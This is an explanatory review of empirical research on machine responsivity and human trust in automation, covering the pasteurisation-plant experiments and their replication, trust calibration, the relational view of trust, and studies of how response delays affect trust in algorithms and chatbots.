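# Machine responsivity and human trust in automation: what empirical studies have found

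## What do responsivity, trust and reliance mean?

Responsivity is the degree to which a machine anticipates and usefully responds to the needs of its user and their shared situation. Automation researchers are interested in it because it may affect trust, meaning whether a pilot, driver or intelligence analyst expects a machine to help, and whether that expectation matches what the machine can do. Few experiments use the word "responsivity", and most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as how fast a machine answers, whether it adjusts to its user, when it interrupts and what it does after a mistake. Several terms in these studies have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary speech.

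### Automation and supervisory control

*Trust in automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defines automation as technology that actively selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Erin Chiou, 2024) points out that other definitions are in use. Some writers use the word to contrast mechanistic systems with systems that learn. Others mean any device that runs without continuous input from an operator, or any function performed by a machine that a person could conceivably perform. The last definition is the broadest, since it covers both thermostats and language models.

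Much of the research on trust in automation assumes supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person, the operator, monitors a largely automatic process and steps in when needed. According to Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, the outcome of interest is usually a kind of signal detection, meaning whether the operator noticed the fault and left the machine alone when there was none.

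Outside the laboratory, operators have both relied on automation inappropriately, which researchers call misuse, and rejected capable automation, which they call disuse. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation.

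### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. An experiment can therefore measure trust only if the operator is uncertain of the outcome and has something to lose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes how experimenters have created this risk, for instance with performance bonuses in a pasteurisation task or the threat of attack on a simulated convoy.

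Lee and See call trust an attitude, though researchers had also defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable and the risky act itself. They relate these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator sees that an automatic controller has kept the pressure steady all week (a belief), feels confident in it (trust), plans to leave it on overnight (an intention) and does so (reliance). Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because even a confident operator may not have time to switch the controller on, or may find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

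Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine or following its advice, whatever one's attitude towards it. Many researchers treat compliance, which means acting on an alarm or a recommendation, as separate. Kohn and colleagues describe compliance as active and reliance, in the narrow sense, as passive. A nurse complies with a monitor by coming when it sounds and relies on it by staying away while it is silent. The distinction matters because frequent false alarms and frequent missed emergencies give a nurse different reasons for caution.

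Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and a machine's actual capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. If an update raised a baggage scanner's accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent and the operator's trust barely moved, resolution would be low. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of the machine. An operator who trusts the scanner equally to detect knives and liquids, when it is good only at detecting knives, has trust with low specificity.

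Calibrating trust assumes that a machine deserves a particular amount of it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual trustworthiness, which depends on the system's characteristics, from perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's impression of those characteristics. That impression influences the person's attitude of trust, which may or may not lead to trusting behaviour. Engineers can build a safe and accurate system, but they can't directly control how trustworthy people think it is. For example, being able to follow a system's inner workings should help people judge it better, but the evidence on whether this raises their trust is mixed.

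In an influential model of trust in organisations, Roger Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence and integrity as the components of perceived trustworthiness. For machines, Lee and See adapt these to performance (how well the machine works), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI, because real trust requires a partner with good will or a sense of obligation, and people can only rely on a machine. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI as something they can trust regardless, citing a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That seems enough for empirical work, since the attitude exists and may have effects whether or not it is philosophically well founded.

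### Three wordings of responsivity

In 2021 Chiou, a human-systems engineer at Arizona State University, and John Lee made responsivity a central term in an article on trusting automation. They treated it more as a goal for designers than as something to measure. They argued that designers should use responsivity to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the person also influences the machine. This reflects a relational view of trust, in which trust develops between person and machine.

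Chiou later returned to the term with Jessica Lee, a colleague at Arizona State. To their knowledge, nobody had yet spelled out what responsivity involves for human–machine systems. They define it as the ability to "anticipate and provide useful responses" across a range of situations, in settings with particular goals. In the project slides *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) word it differently again, as a machine's ability to go beyond "task functional utility" and more fully support human needs and expectations, for example by planning or adapting. They credit the concept to the 2021 article.

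All of these researchers make the needs of people and their joint work the standard, and none of them defines responsivity by speed. They differ on what kind of thing it is. For Chiou and John Lee it has its place in an exchange that runs both ways, while Jessica Lee and her co-authors treat it as an ability of the machine, which is easier to rate. There is also a question of how much credit ordinary competence earns. If responsivity means giving useful responses, doing the task well is part of it. If it means going *beyond* functional utility, doing the task well is only the floor. A pocket calculator that always gives the right sum would get some credit for useful responses and, on a literal reading of the 2025 slides, none for responsivity. (The 2025 team's rating tool still includes items on basic functionality, so they probably don't intend the literal reading.)

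Chiou and Jessica Lee say the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of an individual operator's local goals when the two conflict, so answering a need does not always mean doing what the operator wants.

The idea has an older source in social psychology. Psychologists who study close relationships use the term "perceived partner responsiveness" for a person's sense that a partner understands them, values them and attends to their needs. People who have that sense tend to trust their partner more. Chiou and Jessica Lee trace responsivity to social-psychological theory through a 2007 article on the foundations of trust by the psychologist Jeffry Simpson.

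People respond socially to machines. Lee and See describe research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and software with more tentative phrasing to submissive ones. But *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* notes that trust between two people has a symmetry that trust in a machine lacks, because each person is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust. The shared vocabulary also tends to hide that psychologists define a partner's responsiveness by how it is perceived, whereas the definitions for machines concern what the machine does. A machine could meet a need without its user noticing, or seem attentive without meeting any need. The findings about couples are a reason to expect that responsivity matters for trust in machines, but they can't replace experiments with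 machines.

### A route planner that ignores the driver

People easily confuse responsivity with speed and accuracy. In an invented example, the driver of a rented van 3.4 metres tall enters its height into two route planners and asks for a route without low bridges. The first planner answers in half a second and its arrival times are nearly always right to within two minutes, but its route runs under a bridge with three metres of clearance. The second takes six seconds and misjudges the arrival time by about five minutes, but it is more responsive because it picks a longer road that the van can use.

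The planner that leads to the bridge has the shorter response time, the delay between request and answer. But Chiou and Jessica Lee point out that a fast answer may be a disruptive interruption if it comes at a bad moment. The six-second answer is also useless if it arrives after the van has passed the turning. Delay affects responsivity by affecting whether the answer helps.

Reliability, which means how often a machine performs its function correctly, is harder to separate from responsivity. A planner that sends a tall van towards a low bridge is unreliable if its function is to find a road for that van, but almost perfectly reliable if its function is to find the quickest road between two points. A tester who measures reliability decides what the function is in advance, whereas responsivity also concerns whether the machine is performing the right function for this person at this moment.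 The boundary is somewhat blurred, and some studies of machine error could count as studies of either one.

Transparency is how much the operator can see of how the machine works. The fast planner could display every road it compared and the reasons for its choice, yet still send the van toward the bridge. The driver might notice from the display that the calculation ignored height and avoid the bridge, but the driver would then have made the correction, not the planner. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) likewise lists transparency separately from responsiveness across contexts, and treats both, along with performance, as influences on trust.

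Adaptation is the concept closest to responsivity. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as technology that can change its behaviour to meet users' changing needs, often without explicit instructions. Their framework sorts these systems by what they change and what triggers the change. Here, adaptation means only a change made to fit a particular person, and such a change can miss the need that matters. The fast planner might learn that a driver likes motorways and reorder its routes accordingly, but still include the low bridge. The slow planner might apply the same height filter to every driver without learning anything about them. A still more responsive planner would ask for the vehicle's height as soon as the driver mentioned a rented van, which is the kind of anticipation Chiou and her co-authors mean.

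The driver's trust and behaviour need not match any of this. The driver may trust the fast planner's arrival times but doubt how it handles bridges, and may still follow its route if traffic is building up behind the van.

### How researchers measure trust

Chiou distinguishes defining trust, or describing what it means, from operationalising it, or making it observable and measurable. Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust, which they sort into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Self-report measures are usually questionnaires. The best-known one, a checklist by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, has twelve items about qualities such as the system's reliability, integrity and deceptiveness. Other researchers ask a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Behavioural measures include how often people accept a recommendation, take over control, delegate a task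 or double-check the machine's work. Physiological measures include eye movements, skin conductance, heart rate and brain activity. For instance, researchers interpret frequent glances at the automation as a sign of low trust.

One behavioural measure is the weight of advice. A person gives an estimate *A*, sees the machine's recommendation *R* and then gives a revised estimate *B*. The weight of advice is (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*). Someone who first says 40, sees a recommendation of 60 and moves to 46 has a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means that they adopted it fully. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.3 is also the typical average in such studies. The paper adds that this average can conceal different habits, since a person who ignores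 the advice on 70 per cent of trials and adopts it on the rest has the same average as one who always moves 30 per cent of the way. In the paper's own experiment, with 89 participants estimating proportions of coloured pixels, a simple averaging model fitted people's behaviour best.

Researchers disagree about whether self-reports or behaviour better measure trust. Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring trust* that trust is an attitude, so asking people about it is the more direct method and behaviour is only a proxy. Love and colleagues give more weight to behaviour, arguing that a radiographer's final diagnosis matters more than what the radiographer would report about the software. Both positions are reasonable, because how people regard automation and how they act on its output are separate questions.

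The choice matters because attitude and action often differ. People under a heavy workload may leave a task to a machine they do not trust, and people may rely more on themselves when the risk is high. A self-confident operator may trust a controller and still prefer to do the job by hand. People can therefore rely on a machine whether or not they trust it, which *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* gives as a reason for adding physiological measures. Love and colleagues acknowledge that some studies find a strong relation between reported trust and behaviour. Other studies find a large gap, including one in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot.

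People's reported trust in a system can be higher or lower than their reliance on it would suggest. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their moral judgements about as much in response to advice from either.

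## Why did researchers look beyond reliability?

Most early experiments on trust in automation varied how well the machine worked. In the 1990s, several of them used the same microworld (a simplified computer simulation of a work task), in which the operator ran a milk pasteurisation plant. Their results suggested that trust in a machine depends mainly on its reliability. John Lee, who ran some of these experiments, was later among those who questioned that view.

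### Faults in a simulated milk plant

In the simulated plant, a pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk heated to the right temperature goes to the output vat, milk that is too hot is discarded, and milk that is too cool goes back to be heated again. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They can set the pump's rate by hand or switch on an automatic controller that matches the rate to the incoming flow.

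Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, introduced faults into the pump and its display. The pump could deliver the requested rate exactly, miss it by a constant amount or miss it unpredictably. The display could be accurate or wrong in either of the same two ways, giving nine combinations. When Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, the constant error was 10 per cent, so an operator who asked for 50 litres a second got 55.

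Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to an independent component in the same plant. Operators tended to use automation they trusted and take over from automation they distrusted. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. According to Jieun Lee, trust in the original experiment tended to grow with practice if the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not if the error varied, possibly because an operator can learn to correct for a pump that always runs 10 per cent fast.

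John Lee and Neville Moray had used a similar plant in 1992 to model how trust changes over time. They proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control based on their trust in the controller and their confidence in doing the job by hand. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments. A fault affected trust over several trials, even when the fault itself was brief. In the second experiment, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. These figures don't isolate the effect of trust, but they do show that a machine's reliability is only part of the reason people rely on it.

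A replication has cast doubt on Muir and Moray's famous results. Jieun Lee repeated their experiment with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba, and excluded three who let the plant crash. The replication atlas of FORRT, an organisation for reproducible research, records the version published in 2021 as a failed replication. The students ran the pump automatically 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.67 per cent in the original. They rated their trust at 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with an unpredictable one, but faults in the pump's response to commands had no significant overall effect. Trust correlated with use of the automatic controller at *r* = 0.31, so the two shared about a tenth of their variation, but this figure pools 324 ratings from only nine people.

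Jieun Lee suggests that people today are more used to automation, or that the students found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it. The rebuilt plant also had a default pump rate of 20 litres a second, whereas a diagram of the original showed 80. Some participants could not identify the faults. The replication is too small to overturn the earlier work, but it suggests that the link between trust and use depends a lot on the setting.

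In one discrepancy relevant to responsivity, the two studies differed on which quality of the pump best predicted trust. Muir and Moray had asked separately about the pump's competence, such as whether it produced the requested flow, and its "responsibility", meaning whether it did the job it was designed to do in the plant. Competence was the better predictor in the original study, but in the replication responsibility accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, compared with 62 per cent for competence. Perhaps the students cared more about whether the pump helped the plant as a whole than whether it carried out each command. But the two ratings correlated at 0.79, so it is hard to tell them apart.

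None of these experiments compared reliability with responsivity. The pump could work well or badly, but it couldn't detect that the operator was busy with the heater and offer to take over. The experiments are good evidence that faults affect trust, but they don't show what else might affect it.

### How much does performance matter?

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to compare a robot's performance with other influences on trust. They found 29 empirical studies of trust in robots, of which 10 reported usable correlations and 11 usable differences between experimental groups. They sorted the influences into those related to the robot, the person and the environment, which included teamwork and the task. They divided the robot's features into performance, such as reliability and false alarm rate, and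 attributes, such as personality, closeness to the person and how humanlike it was.

| Influence on trust | Average correlation, *r* (studies) | Average group difference, *d* (studies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Each *d* is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. With a *d* of 0.71, the average person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about 76 per cent of the other group do. With a *d* of 0.47, the figure is about 68 per cent.

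Performance ranks first in both columns, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimental figures for performance and for the person each rest on only two studies. The two performance studies agree closely, but the two studies of the person found 0.01 and −0.88. Attributes made almost no difference in the correlational studies and a moderate difference in the experiments. Hancock and colleagues had too few studies to separate teamwork from other features of the environment, and they gave no estimate for how well a robot responds to its user's needs. They also point out that researchers almost always measured trust by asking people once, after a particular interaction, which can't reveal much about how trust develops.

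Later reviews found a wider range of influences on trust. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found that characteristics of the person, the AI system and the context all predicted trust. The predictors included reliability and a humanlike appearance or manner, and some had nothing to do with how well the system performed. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it.

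Reliability isn't the only thing that affects trust. But a humanlike voice may raise trust without making the machine any more useful, so these findings are as much a reason to worry about overtrust as to care less about reliability.

### The relational argument

Chiou and John Lee's 2021 article gives a different reason to look beyond reliability, which is that the work is changing. The automatic pump does one job when somebody switches it on, but a more capable machine may choose what to do next, so the person works alongside it more than they supervise it. Many organisations have also moved from hierarchies to flatter structures, with fewer fixed procedures for deciding who does what. Lee and See had already observed in 2004 that trust matters more in such organisations because it can replace direct supervision and fixed rules.

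When a machine has more initiative and there are fewer rules, its goals may conflict with those of the person working with it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, adopts much of this argument. It describes how an AI system may act on a broader range of information than the person has. The person may then distrust the system even though it performs well. Suppose a military logistics system sends one unit's spare fuel to another unit that needs it more. The first unit's quartermaster might know that the system's calculations are almost always right and still not expect it to serve the unit's interests. If trust is an expectation that the machine will help with one's own goals, more accurate calculations won't remove this distrust.

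Chiou and John Lee use four concepts to explain how trust develops under these conditions: situation, semiotics, sequence and strategy. A situation consists of each side's choices and how each side's outcome depends on what the other chooses. Researchers often write it as a two-by-two table, a method from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. In an invented example, a person unloads lorries and a robot loads them, and both need the same loading bay. Each can share the bay or keep it. The table gives the person's points first, then the robot's.

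| | Robot shares | Robot holds on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person shares** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Person holds on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In any single encounter, the person earns more by holding on than by sharing, whether the robot shares (4 points instead of 3) or holds on (2 instead of 1), and the same is true for the robot. But if both hold on, they earn a total of only four points, compared with six if both share. The person can't predict whether the robot will share from knowing that it loads pallets with 99 per cent accuracy. If the two only had to avoid driving down the same aisle at once, they would need to coordinate, but neither would have to give anything up.

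Semiotics concerns the signals each side gives and how the other interprets them. A robot that waits at the edge of the bay might be giving way or might have broken down. Sequence matters because the result of one encounter affects the next. A person who has shared twice and got nothing back will probably not share a third time. A strategy is a way of acting over a series of encounters. For example, a robot that responds to sharing by sharing might keep cooperation going when the situation would otherwise favour competition.

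Chiou and John Lee conclude that designers should aim to support this process of trusting, not to maximise trust or even to calibrate it.

Chiou and Jessica Lee contrast the relational view with an older approach that treats the operator as an information processor with limited capacity. Under that approach, the way to fix a problem with trust is to present the right information at the right time. They agree that operators need good information, but they think it often isn't enough for complex work, where people must make hard decisions while still uncertain. Too much information can also tire people, who may then hand the machine both the decision and their sense of responsibility for it. The relational view takes the operator and machine together as its smallest unit of study, because the average performance of operators and of machines may not show how well a particular pair works together.

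### Is calibration enough?

The case against calibration rests partly on studies in which better-calibrated trust did not improve performance. One explanation, from Chiou and John Lee and quoted in the National Academies report, is that calibration makes no difference if the person and the machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. Suppose a radiographer and a computer program each misread 10 scans out of 100. If they misread the same 10, the radiographer can't get more than 90 right by choosing when to follow the program. If they misread different ones, the radiographer could get all 100 right by choosing perfectly. Chiou and John Lee also point out that it can be sensible to rely on a machine that is worse than the person at a task, because this frees the person to do something more important.

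Neither point shows that calibration is the wrong goal. A radiographer who knows which scans the program can't handle can send them to a colleague. Someone who hands a task to a machine that does it worse needs to know fairly accurately how much worse, to judge whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes. Lee and See's framework already allows for this because it separates trust from the decision to rely on the machine.

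Defenders of calibration can also reply that we still need a standard for judging whether a process of building trust has succeeded. A fraudster may be attentive, answer every worry and build trust over many meetings. If someone comes to trust a machine through a similar process and it then fails them, the process has gone badly, and the obvious explanation is that they trusted the machine more than was warranted. Calibration could also cover more than competence. For example, a person's expectation of how likely the robot at the loading bay is to share can be accurate or inaccurate.

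The relational view is easier to defend when the machine adjusts to the person. Suppose the robot shares only with people who have recently shared with it. If a person distrusts the robot and holds on to the bay, the robot does the same, and the distrust proves accurate. Trust also proves accurate, because the robot shares with a person who trusts it enough to share. Both people are well calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one outcome to the other, yet the pair that shares earns six points per encounter and the pair that doesn't earns four. This seems to be the strongest part of Chiou and John Lee's case, and it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Designers still need to calibrate trust, but when a machine's behaviour depends on how people treat it, they also have to consider which pattern of behaviour they are encouraging.

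It is less clear how anyone could show that the relational view is wrong. Chiou and Jessica Lee acknowledge the criticism that it needs to be made measurable, and agree that useful concepts should be testable and falsifiable. But the four concepts are broad enough to fit almost any result. A researcher can credit the sequence of encounters if trust rises after the robot gives way, or say the person misread the signal if it doesn't. Chiou and Jessica Lee are developing responsivity into a set of items that people can rate, but that work is at an early stage. A more direct test would compare two equally reliable machines that differ only in how they respond to people. If trust and cooperation were the same with both, even where goals conflicted, that would be strong evidence against the relational view.

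Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw start instead from interdependence, or how each party's work depends on the other's. The National Academies report uses their term "directability", the ability to influence others' behaviour and be influenced in turn. Directability is easier to check than responsivity, because a tester can see whether an operator can redirect a robot halfway through a task. But it also covers less. A route planner is directable if it lets a van driver drag the route away from a low bridge, but the driver still has to notice the bridge.

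### The National Academies report

The National Academies committee's report, sponsored by a US Air Force research laboratory, has a chapter on trust in AI teammates. The committee thought earlier research had paid too little attention to organisations and had defined trust too narrowly, as relying on a machine or complying with it. It suggested that responsivity might help people who work with AI more than transparency or explainability would. The chapter takes its definition of responsivity from Chiou and John Lee's article, reprints the article's diagram and quotes it at length, so it is stronger evidence that their argument was influential than that it is correct.

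Some of the committee's proposals would make the argument easier to test. The committee recommends describing experiments by their situation structure, the kind of two-by-two table used for the loading bay. Researchers could then check whether studies that seem to contradict each other had put people in different situations. It also recommends measuring cooperation, including through "strain tests", in which one team member can help another only by giving something up. Psychologists know that passing such a test strengthens trust between people. An experimenter could have the loading robot give up its slot when the person falls behind, and see whether the person later does the same for the robot.

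The committee also wants researchers to measure distrust separately, because someone who suspects that a system has been hacked may be in a different state of mind from someone who doubts its accuracy. It notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and differences in their general readiness to trust do not explain the split well. Its other proposals are to model how trust changes over time and to study how it spreads through networks of people and machines.

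The committee still accepts that the older measures, reliance and compliance, may be the right ones when a machine has a narrow, well-defined role, which would include the automatic pump. Only six of the 57 research objectives in the full report come from the chapter on trust. A later workshop at a US Navy research centre chose five top priorities from the 57. None was specifically about trust, although Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that responsivity would help with several of them.

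## Do people trust a machine more when it answers faster?

Response time is the easiest part of responsivity to study, because an experimenter can change the delay before a machine's answers appear without changing the answers. Designers have mostly assumed that shorter is better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) traces this assumption to early studies of computer use, which produced rules of thumb still in use: an answer within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second keeps the user's train of thought going, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. These rules concern comfort and concentration rather than trust, since a slow answer can annoy a user who still believes it.

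Speed might suggest competence. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the designers of compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots, thought people might see faster answers as more reliable. But people often treat time as a sign of care. In a 2004 experiment by Kruger and colleagues, participants thought more highly of a painting if they believed it had taken the artist 18 hours rather than four. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) describes newer experiments in which people saw slow, deliberate thinkers as more intelligent and reliable than intuitive ones, even when both got accurate results.

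### Fast and slow predictions

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants to test whether people judge slow predictions from an algorithm as favorably as slow predictions from a person. In Study 1, 304 people imagined being university admissions officers predicting how well applicants would do. In Study 2, 302 people imagined predicting sales for a consumer goods company. Some participants consulted a colleague, and the others consulted an algorithm called StatCast. Each participant read six short scenarios, three in which the prediction came "immediately" and three in which it came "after a long pause", or similar wording. Participants rated how accurate each prediction was, then said how likely they would be to use the fast and slow ones as their own.

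| Effect of a slow prediction (*dz*) | Colleague | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, judged accuracy | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| Study 1, willingness to use | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Study 2, judged accuracy | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| Study 2, willingness to use | 0.21 | −0.17 |

*dz* is the average difference between a person's ratings of slow and fast predictions, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive figure means people rated the slow predictions higher. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, so people rated the algorithm's slow predictions only slightly lower than its fast ones, and in Study 1 the difference only just reached statistical significance. They rated the colleague's slow predictions higher than the fast ones, and this difference was larger than the algorithm's in Study 1 and about the same size in Study 2.

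The penalty for slow answers may grow as people get used to an algorithm. In Study 5, 236 people each rated the quality of twelve real forecasts of English football matches on a seven-point scale. They were told either that all the forecasts had come quickly or that all had come slowly. On the first match, the fast group's average rating was 4.77 and the slow group's was 4.33. By the last match, the fast group's average was almost unchanged at 4.74, but the slow group's had fallen to 3.96.

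In Study 6, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague instead. Their ratings were somewhat higher after a slow prediction (3.90 out of 7) than after a fast one (3.48). Another 50 people who read nothing about speed averaged 3.54, almost the same as for fast predictions. Slow predictions seem to reduce people's willingness to rely on an algorithm more than fast predictions increase it.

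These are all ratings, and most concern whether a prediction is accurate, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust. Study 7 measured reliance. Two hundred people, half in Britain and half in the United States, saw twelve football forecasts, each shown with a response time of either 0.9 to 2.9 seconds (fast) or 10.9 to 12.9 seconds (slow). Each person then chose three forecasts to bet on and earned five pence for each one that came true. Fast forecasts made up 381 of the 600 choices, or 63.5 per cent. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, although each person made three. Even with only 200 independent choices, however, a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance.

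Americans, who knew less about the league, chose fast forecasts 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for the British. Perhaps people rely on speed when they have little other information. In this case, fast forecasts were no more likely to come true, because Efendić and colleagues had assigned the response times at random.

An important limit of this research is that participants never had to wait for the algorithm. They only read a phrase or a number, such as "11.4 seconds", that told them how long it had taken. Someone who actually waits that long also gets bored, looks at the problem again or wonders whether the connection has dropped.

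### What effort explains

Efendić and colleagues think that people read a delay as effort. Effort is a good sign when the task is hard, because hard tasks require it. When the task is easy, effort is not a good sign and may even be a bad one. People think prediction is hard for a person and easy for a computer, so the same delay could make them trust a person's prediction more and an algorithm's less.

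Study 3 tested this with 486 people and the sales scenario. About 81 per cent of those asked about humans said that predicting sales was difficult for humans, and about 79 per cent of those asked about algorithms said that it was easy for algorithms. Participants also rated slow predictions as having taken more effort, whether they came from the colleague or from StatCast.

People rated the colleague's slow predictions 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and the fast ones 3.34. The effort ratings accounted for this difference, since people who thought the colleague had worked harder also thought the prediction was better. The algorithm, StatCast, scored 4.69 for its slow predictions and 4.91 for its fast ones, and ratings of its effort and accuracy were unrelated.

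So the effort explanation accounts for only half of the reversal, because it can explain why people give a slow algorithm no credit for its apparent hard work, but not why they rate it lower. Efendić and colleagues suggest that a slow algorithm might seem buggy, which would fit the results, though they didn't test it. If a cash register took ten seconds to add two prices, for example, most people would probably think it was broken.

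The human effect in Study 3 was also much larger than before (*dz* = 0.85). The wording of the accuracy question may have contributed, because it began by reminding participants of the quick or delayed response, which hints that speed ought to matter. Efendić and colleagues point out that they found the penalty for slow algorithms in other studies without this reminder, so the wording probably affects the size of the results more than their direction.

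A delay could also signal doubt. In other research, people watching someone decide took slowness as a sign of inner conflict and speed as a sign of confidence. Efendić et al. argue that doubt can't be the main signal here, because the colleague's slow predictions would then have seemed worse. That seems right for the colleague but is less clear for the algorithm, whose slow predictions did seem worse.

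### When people have to wait

Joon Sung Park and colleagues got a different result by making people wait. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes their online and in-person experiments, first published in 2019. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks with good or bad advice from either a fast or a slow algorithm. Those with the slow algorithm followed good advice more, and bad advice somewhat less, than those with the fast one.

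With the delay, people's reliance tracked the quality of the algorithm's advice more closely, which is the behavioural counterpart of what Lee and See call resolution. If slowness had only made the algorithm look thoughtful, people should have followed its bad advice more as well. In interviews with Park, many of the in-person participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of making the estimate with the algorithm's. This suggests that the delay worked by giving people time to check, and it might have worked just as well if they had attributed it to a bad internet connection.

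Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, also found that algorithm aversion was lower when answers came more slowly. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, even when the algorithm outperforms them. In a laboratory experiment with money at stake, 116 students received AI advice after a short or long response time. The result was the same for tasks that called for quick, intuitive thinking and tasks that called for slow, effortful thinking.

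That contradicts the simplest reading of Efendić and colleagues' results, though 116 students is a small sample to divide between two speeds and two kinds of task. Less aversion also helps people only when the advice is better than their own judgement, whereas the effect Park found helps whether the advice is good or bad.

### Delays in chatbots

Some modern chatbots work through a problem at length before they reply, and many services let users choose between a fast mode and a "thinking" mode. The slower mode often gives better answers, so people may learn to associate waiting with quality. To measure how the wait itself affects trust, researchers have to vary it independently of the answer.

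Tan and colleagues tested this with 240 American adults who already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person completed three tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others had advisory ones, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a change of career. The first word of every answer appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest always followed at the same pace. During the wait, the screen showed a pulsing cursor but no message about what the model was doing.

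People who waited 2 seconds for answers rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 versus 6.44). The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent or how much text they copied, even though a person in the 20-second group who sent six prompts spent two minutes waiting.

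Tan and colleagues measured trust separately from thoughtfulness, by asking participants how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant." The delay made no significant difference. Average ratings ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the groups, which left little room for an increase, and a single question could have missed a subtler effect. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that a short pause makes people trust a chatbot more.

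The participants' comments suggest why the average effect might be small. Among the 140 who noticed a delay, about 45 per cent said it had made little or no difference to them. About 31 per cent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14 per cent suspected a technical problem, most commonly after the longest waits. A 20-second wait can therefore suggest careful work to one user and a fault to another, and an average rating will not show this difference. Only five people said they had used the time productively, for example by planning their next question, which is quite unlike Park's interviews. Park's participants had their own judgement to compare with the algorithm's, whereas someone waiting for a slogan may have nothing to check until it arrives.

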